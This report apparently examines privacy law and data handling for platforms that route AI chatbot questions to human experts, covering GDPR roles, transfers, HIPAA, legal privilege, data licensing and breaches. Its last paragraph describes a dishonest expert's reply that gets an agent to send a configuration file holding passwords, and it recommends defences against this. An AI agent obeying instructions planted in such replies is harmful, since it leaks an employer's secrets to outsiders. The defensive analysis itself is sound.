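| The whole hospital letter | Takes sertraline 50 mg; normal kidney function; no earlier ulcer; no allergies | The hospital's reasoning, and anything the software failed to extract |
| Card details and past purchases | Nothing | Nothing |

Software told to remove "sensitive" material could easily delete any mention of sertraline, an antidepressant, along with the page about her depression. But sertraline and ibuprofen both raise the risk of stomach bleeding, and taking them together raises it further. A doctor who doesn't know about the sertraline might approve two weeks of ibuprofen, while one who does might suggest a gel or add a medicine to protect the stomach. The reduced file therefore keeps the drug, even though any doctor can guess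 the diagnosis from it. Alcohol also adds to the risk, so the AI system should ask everyone with a painkiller question about drinking and other medicines, which is safer than relying on 46 messages to contain the answer.

Suppose leaving Inês's sertraline out of the question lowers the doctor's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, and a wrong answer costs $2,000. The omission costs an expected $100 per question. If the doctor's copy has an 18 percent chance of leaking over ten years, and a leak would do Inês $300 of harm, leaving the drug out saves at most $54. Leaving out her name barely lowers the doctor's accuracy and makes a leak much less harmful. Identifying details should be removed first, then facts that don't bear on the question, and the relevant facts should stay.

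A lawyer does need the two parties' names, to check for conflicts of interest. The platform can show her the names first and the facts only after she confirms she has no conflict. The American Bar Association (ABA) separates information in a similar way on its free question site. Users answer questions to show that they are eligible, but according to the ABA's *Attorney Agreement*, lawyers see only information associated with their client's legal issue.

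### Who decides what happens to the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the main duties to the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data for the controller and may act only on the controller's documented instructions. A company's role depends on what it does, even if its contract says otherwise.

The platform that serves Inês is a controller because it designs the chat, picks the doctor and decides how long to keep the file. The website is probably one too, since it chose to collect health questions. The two may be joint controllers, in which case they must agree on who does what. Some expert services acknowledge that they are controllers. proSapient's *Privacy Notice* states that the company, which connects clients with industry experts, is a controller. Epoq Legal, a British online legal service, says the same in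 its *Privacy Notice* and explains that it decides when, why and how to process the data.

The complaint in *Larson v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), a proposed class action over JustAnswer's subscriptions, quotes a 2021 copy of the company's terms. They say the site exists solely to "broker relationships" between experts and customers, and that the experts are independent providers who, like the customers, are "simply Users of the Site". That wording may help with liability for advice, but it wouldn't stop JustAnswer from being a data controller in Europe. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in advertisements its users had written.

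The doctor's role is less clear. Much of the argument for treating her as a separate controller comes from her professional independence. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a law firm that a client hires to handle a dispute. The firm is a controller because it decides for itself which information to use and how. Doctors also have duties that a processor couldn't fulfil. A German doctor must keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends, so she can't promise to delete them when a platform tells her to.

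There is a strong argument that a doctor who writes her own answer and keeps her own notes is a separate controller of the personal data. A doctor who spends three minutes approving a draft on the platform's screen decides only the medical question and has no say over what the file contains or where it goes. She looks more like a joint controller, or like someone working under the platform's authority. An engineer who labels test cases to the platform's specification is probably a processor.

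A controller needs its own legal ground for using the data, must answer patients who ask for a copy, and must normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours. A doctor who earns $4.50 per check cannot realistically do this work herself, so the platform should agree in writing to do it for her and should tell Inês whom to contact.

The legal ground for answering Inês is her contract with the service. Health data needs a second justification, and the two likely ones here are her explicit consent and the provision for care given by, or under the responsibility of, a professional bound by secrecy. The second fits the doctor's answer but is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers alone. Nobody knows whether a doctor will see the letter when Inês uploads it, so the platform should ask for her explicit consent first. The regulation also limits data to what is necessary for the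 purpose, so reducing the file is a legal duty as well as a precaution.

Data protection law still applies to the platform's file after Inês's name is removed, because the platform can match the case number to her. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An EU agency had sent Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, with code numbers in place of names. The agency still had to tell those people in advance that an outside firm might receive their comments. Inês's data may likewise not be personal for the doctor, but the platform has to tell Inês that a doctor will see it.

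### When the expert is abroad

A platform that promises answers around the clock will be tempted to use a Portuguese-licensed doctor who lives in Bangkok. If she opens a patient's file there, that counts as sending the data to Thailand, even if she never downloads it. The platform then needs a legal tool for the transfer, usually the European Commission's standard contract clauses, and has to check that Thai law wouldn't undermine them. Transfers to countries whose data protection the Commission has recognised as adequate don't need this, nor do transfers to American companies that have certified themselves under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

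The regulators' guidance makes an exception for a controller's own employees. If a doctor employed by the platform opens the file while travelling, this is not legally a transfer because the data hasn't gone to a separate organisation, but the platform must still keep it secure. An independent doctor is a separate organisation, so if she opens the file in the same place, that can count as a transfer.

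In May 2025, Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely view European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. A platform could avoid this problem by sending European health questions only to doctors in Europe. Fewer experts would then be available and users would wait longer, but the router can account for this delay as it does any other.

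Under the privacy policy that JustAnswer (2020) published with its browser add-on, customers consented to the transfer of their information to the United States and other countries simply by using the service. When a transfer rests on consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be explicit and to follow a warning about the risks, so such a clause would probably not allow the platform to send Inês's letter to a doctor in Bangkok.

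### When an expert's check counts as human review

Inês decides whether to take the ibuprofen, so advice to her is not an automated decision about her. If an insurer lets software refuse her claim, that is an automated decision, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives her the right to human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the refusal. The insurer might buy the human review from an expert platform.

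Under the European regulators' guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data, so clicking "approve" would not be enough. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human involvement in some decisions to remove drivers was little more than symbolic. That year, in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A platform that sends an insurer a risk score could therefore be making the decision, even though an employee of the insurer signs the decision letter.

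The platform has to leave enough in the file for the expert to review the case properly. A doctor who reviews a refused claim needs the policy terms, the medical evidence and Inês's own explanation, including facts that the software ignored. Three minutes with a summary written by that software would rarely be enough. The insurer can test the arrangement by having independent doctors audit the refusals. If reviewers reverse two of 1,000 refusals and the independent doctors find that 80 were wrong, the reviewers have caught at most two of the 80, which is hardly a safeguard, however qualified they are.

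### Which American platforms fall under health-privacy law

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers health insurers, companies that process claims, and doctors and clinics that exchange certain information electronically, chiefly when they bill insurers. It also covers companies that handle patient data for them. Coverage depends on who handles the data, not on the subject of the conversation. A question about ibuprofen is covered when a patient asks it through her hospital's app, but usually not when she types it into a general chatbot.

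The online autism care provider AnswersNow has a HIPAA notice, *Notice of Privacy Practices* (2026), that tells patients how to get a copy of their records. JustAnswer, by contrast, sells subscriptions directly to the public, though its sites include AskWomensHealth.com, according to the FTC. If neither the company nor the doctors bill insurers for the answers, HIPAA probably doesn't apply, even though a licensed doctor may be writing them.

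Outside HIPAA, patients rely largely on the platform's own promises. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told CyberScoop (*Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules*, 2026) that no comprehensive federal limit stops companies from selling patients' information to data brokers. A few laws offer partial protection. The FTC can act against companies that break their promises, as it did in 2023 against BetterHelp, which connects customers with therapists. BetterHelp had shared customers' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook and other advertisers, and it paid $7.8 million for refunds. Since 2024, Washington State has required consent for much of this sharing and let consumers sue.

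HIPAA's rule that companies disclose only the minimum necessary information doesn't apply when they send information to a provider for treatment. A covered platform could therefore lawfully send the doctor all 14 pages, and any reduction would be its own choice.

### Professional secrecy before and after a lawyer joins

Doctors and lawyers have a duty to keep their clients' secrets, whichever privacy law applies. In Germany, a doctor or lawyer who reveals a client's secret without permission commits a crime, and since 2017 the same provision has also covered outside companies that help them with their work. Engineers and appliance technicians have no such duty unless a contract creates one.

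For legal questions, the important protection is attorney–client privilege, which stops an opponent from forcing a client to reveal what she told her lawyer in confidence. But a platform's customer usually talks to software first, and privilege may not cover that conversation. If a tenant admits to the chatbot that she damaged a wall, and a lawyer joins ten minutes later, the landlord's lawyer may try to obtain the earlier messages.

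Two American courts reached different conclusions about whether material people produced online was legally protected. In *Barton v. U.S. District Court* (2005), people who thought a medicine had harmed them filled in a questionnaire on a law firm's website. They had to accept a statement that the form did not create an attorney–client relationship. A federal appeals court, applying California law, still held that their answers were privileged, because people looking for a lawyer can speak in confidence before hiring one. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had produced with Claude and later given to his lawyers, because Claude is not a lawyer, the supplier's privacy policy allowed disclosure to others, and his lawyers had not told him to use it.

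An escalation platform falls between these cases. Its chatbot is closer to the questionnaire if the customer has asked for a lawyer and the chatbot is collecting facts for that lawyer. It is closer to Heppner's use of Claude if the customer was asking the AI system for advice and only later decided to pay for a lawyer. A platform that wants to protect the customer should ask at the start whether she wants a lawyer, explain that the lawyer will receive her answers in confidence, and avoid collecting admissions until it has done both.

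Sites' terms differ on when protection begins. LegalGuides' *Legal Disclaimer* (2026) denies any privilege until the customer has booked a paid consultation, both sides have signed a letter and the consultation has begun. SmartLegal AI's *Terms and Conditions*, from a company whose chatbot collects enquiries for lawyers, does not specify when the lawyer-client relationship forms. The ABA's test version of the agreement for a free question site starts the relationship when a lawyer answers and limits it to that answer. None of these terms binds a court, and LegalGuides' disclaimer is stricter than *Barton*.

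Publishing a conversation threatens legal privilege more than a disclaimer does, because privilege depends on confidentiality. According to Onerep's *Is JustAnswer legit?* (2026), JustAnswer may post completed conversations publicly. A customer can ask for personal details to be removed, but the question stays up. Onerep concludes that no privilege protects these conversations. That goes too far for a private exchange with a lawyer, but a customer who had agreed to publication would struggle to argue that she expected confidentiality.

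### Selling the conversations

Platforms can also license customers' conversations to AI developers. Pearl offers a licence to more than 30 million exchanges between customers and experts, about 7.5 billion words in all, according to *How Pearl Works with AI Labs and Research Teams*, a post on its blog (marcuspark, 2025). It adds around 5 million exchanges a year. About a fifth of the material has never been public, including unanswered questions and answers that customers rated badly, and the post suggests that this part may be the most valuable.

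Pearl can also supply more than a billion chatbot conversations. These outnumber the expert exchanges by over 30 to one, so most of the people in them presumably never reached an expert. Pearl also uses past conversations in its own service. Its AI answers draw on what it calls "hundreds of thousands of real customer interactions", and the matching system it describes searches old conversations for an expert who has solved a similar rare problem. A customer who asks for the best expert might expect that last use, but she would be less likely to expect Pearl to sell her conversation to another company.

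JustAnswer's 2020 policy was broad enough to allow such sales. The company said that it removed identifying details from data or combined it into totals, and could then use and disclose it "for any business purpose". It kept questions and answers until it decided that they had no further commercial significance. Customers could refuse marketing emails, personalised advertising and some sharing with partners. They could also ask the company to delete a post, though it warned that it could not always do so. The policy, which applied to experts as well as customers, offered no way to refuse the reuse of de-identified conversations. The company may have changed these terms since, but Pearl's pages about data licensing don't describe an opt-out for either group.

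Whether this is lawful depends largely on how well Pearl removes identities. Pearl claims in *How Pearl Stacks Up Against Other Leading AI Training Data Companies* (marcuspark, 2025) that its data is "100% rights-clean" and that it operates within the GDPR and California's privacy law. The same post promises buyers that they can trace the data back to the experts who created it. Data that can be traced to a named expert is not anonymous for that expert. Customers are also hard to anonymize in a long exchange, because a rare disease, a small town and a profession can together identify someone whose name has been removed.

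By Pearl's count, about 23 percent of the 30 million questions, or roughly 7 million, come from outside the United States. The GDPR would require explicit consent or another specific exception before the sale of a European's health question, unless the data were truly anonymous. "Clean rights" may mean only that Pearl owns the copyright or has a licence to the text, which is separate from the customer's privacy. The sale is also difficult to reverse, because nobody can easily remove a post from a model trained on it, even if the customer has the post deleted from the website.

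Pearl may still be working out some of its rights to data. It has advertised for a *Director of AI Data Solutions* to build a licensing strategy with the legal department, so that Pearl can "responsibly reuse and monetize data across customers" while respecting privacy and contracts. These customers seem to be AI developers rather than people with sick pets, so the advertisement doesn't contradict the claim about the archive.

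Other arrangements raise fewer objections. Pearl's *Expert Data Licensing Services* describes recruiting 25 to 30 lawyers for a set period to grade AI-generated legal answers. Those lawyers know what they are selling, and the work doesn't require questions from real customers. Internet Brands, which owns the lawyer directory Avvo, takes a broad licence to the personal details that people enter in its lawyer services, but only to enable their use of those services. A platform that wants to sell conversations could ask customers for permission after they receive the answer, without penalizing those who refuse, and ask the expert separately. Far fewer people would probably agree, which may be why services prefer a clause in the privacy policy.

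### How helpers have exposed data

Several exposures happened without a break-in. In November 2017 a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk reported seeing an Uber receipt with a passenger's full name and the addresses of the trip. The receipt came from Expensify, an expenses company that advertised software for reading receipts and sent people some of the receipts the software couldn't read. Expensify doesn't seem to have published how many receipts strangers saw. The workers needed only the date and the total, so Expensify could have cropped each image to show just those.

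In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors hired to improve Meta's AI had also read users' real chatbot conversations, which contained names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies. One contractor estimated that more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week included personal details. Meta said it had strict rules on who could see such data. The contractors' accounts are not a random sample, so the true share of chats that include personal details is unknown.

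Sloppy sharing is another cause. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, the company behind HiL-Bench, had left 85 Google documents open to anyone with the link. They included confidential client projects, and some listed contractors' private email addresses and pay details.

Thieves also target the systems that human reviewers use. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that the identity documents of about 70,000 users might have been exposed through an outside customer-support provider. Support staff had needed the documents to review those users' appeals against decisions about their age. Such appeals resemble escalation, because people check for mistakes made by an automated or routine process. Deleting each document as soon as the reviewer had decided the appeal would have left far fewer to steal.

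The largest known data theft from an expert-labour firm was at Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed the breach. It began with malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. A service that passes customers' questions to several models might well use the same library. According to Alger (2026), in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, the thieves reportedly took four terabytes, though that size is unconfirmed, and the material on a leak site included internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

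Mercor told its experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, that an intruder had access from 24 to 30 March and had downloaded personal data. It had first emailed them about the incident in early April, but the detailed notice came nearly three months after the intrusion ended. The notice offers two years of credit monitoring and gives no total number of victims. Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April, according to Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026).

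The victims in the Mercor case were the experts, and the identity checks and recorded interviews that help a platform vet people also create files worth stealing. A platform can record that it checked a lawyer's passport, with the date and result, and then delete the image. It may need to keep an interview video until the applicant can no longer dispute the decision, but not for years afterwards.

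### Agents that send out an employer's files

A software agent can expose more than its user's own data, because it often works with an employer's code or a client's documents. In its launch post on Y Combinator, Humwork promises that users can connect an agent to its experts in under a minute and then carry on without leaving their work. An employee could therefore connect one before the company's security staff know, and might not notice when a session goes to a stranger. The post describes no data safeguards. Humwork's software reportedly strips personal details from sessions, but that wouldn't remove a trade secret, a password in an odd format, or the price in an unsigned contract.

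Sending the engineer less data prevents leaks better than filtering more heavily. Suppose a session contains 40 confidential items and a filter has a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent. If the agent sends only the failing function and its error message, and these contain four confidential items, the chance falls to 19 percent. Preparing the extract takes some computing, and the engineer may have to ask for another file.

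American and European law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so an employer weakens its claim if its agent passes source code to an outsider with no confidentiality agreement. The ABA's model conduct rules for lawyers are stricter, and let a lawyer discuss a case with an outside colleague as a hypothetical as long as the listener has no reasonable chance of working out who the client is. A law firm's agent should do the same, asking whether "a clause of this kind" would hold up and using invented names and amounts. If the question makes sense only with the real contract, the firm needs the client's informed consent before the agent sends it.

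The employer should decide in advance which outside services its agents may call, and block the rest at the network level. For permitted services, the software can show an employee the exact text and files before sending them, and keep a copy. People who see twenty requests a day will start to approve them without reading, so the employer should require approval only for client files and code that it has marked as secret. The expert can view the material in a remote window that doesn't allow downloads, but could still photograph the screen.

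An attacker can also exploit the expert's reply, because it goes straight into the text that the agent works from. A dishonest expert could write that she needs the configuration file to find the bug. That file often contains passwords, and an agent that treats her reply as an instruction would send it. The employer's software should therefore treat the reply as advice from an outsider and apply the same limits to every later file the agent tries to send.
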